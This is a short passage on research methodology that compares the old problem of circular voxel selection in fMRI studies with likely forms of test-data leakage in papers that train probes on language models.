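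The 2008 fMRI rate is a poor guide to probing papers, because selecting and testing voxels on the same data was accepted practice then, while most researchers who train probes now report held-out scores. A survey of probing papers would probably find few classifiers scored on their own training data, but more cases where the layer was chosen by test score, the sign was set on the test items, or the same templates appeared in both the training and test sets. Papers often leave out these details. Vul and colleagues had to write to researchers to learn how they had chosen their voxels, and Zeng and colleagues set aside 602 of 867 studies because the test was unclear or did not use fold results. A reliable count for language models will probably require reading the code.
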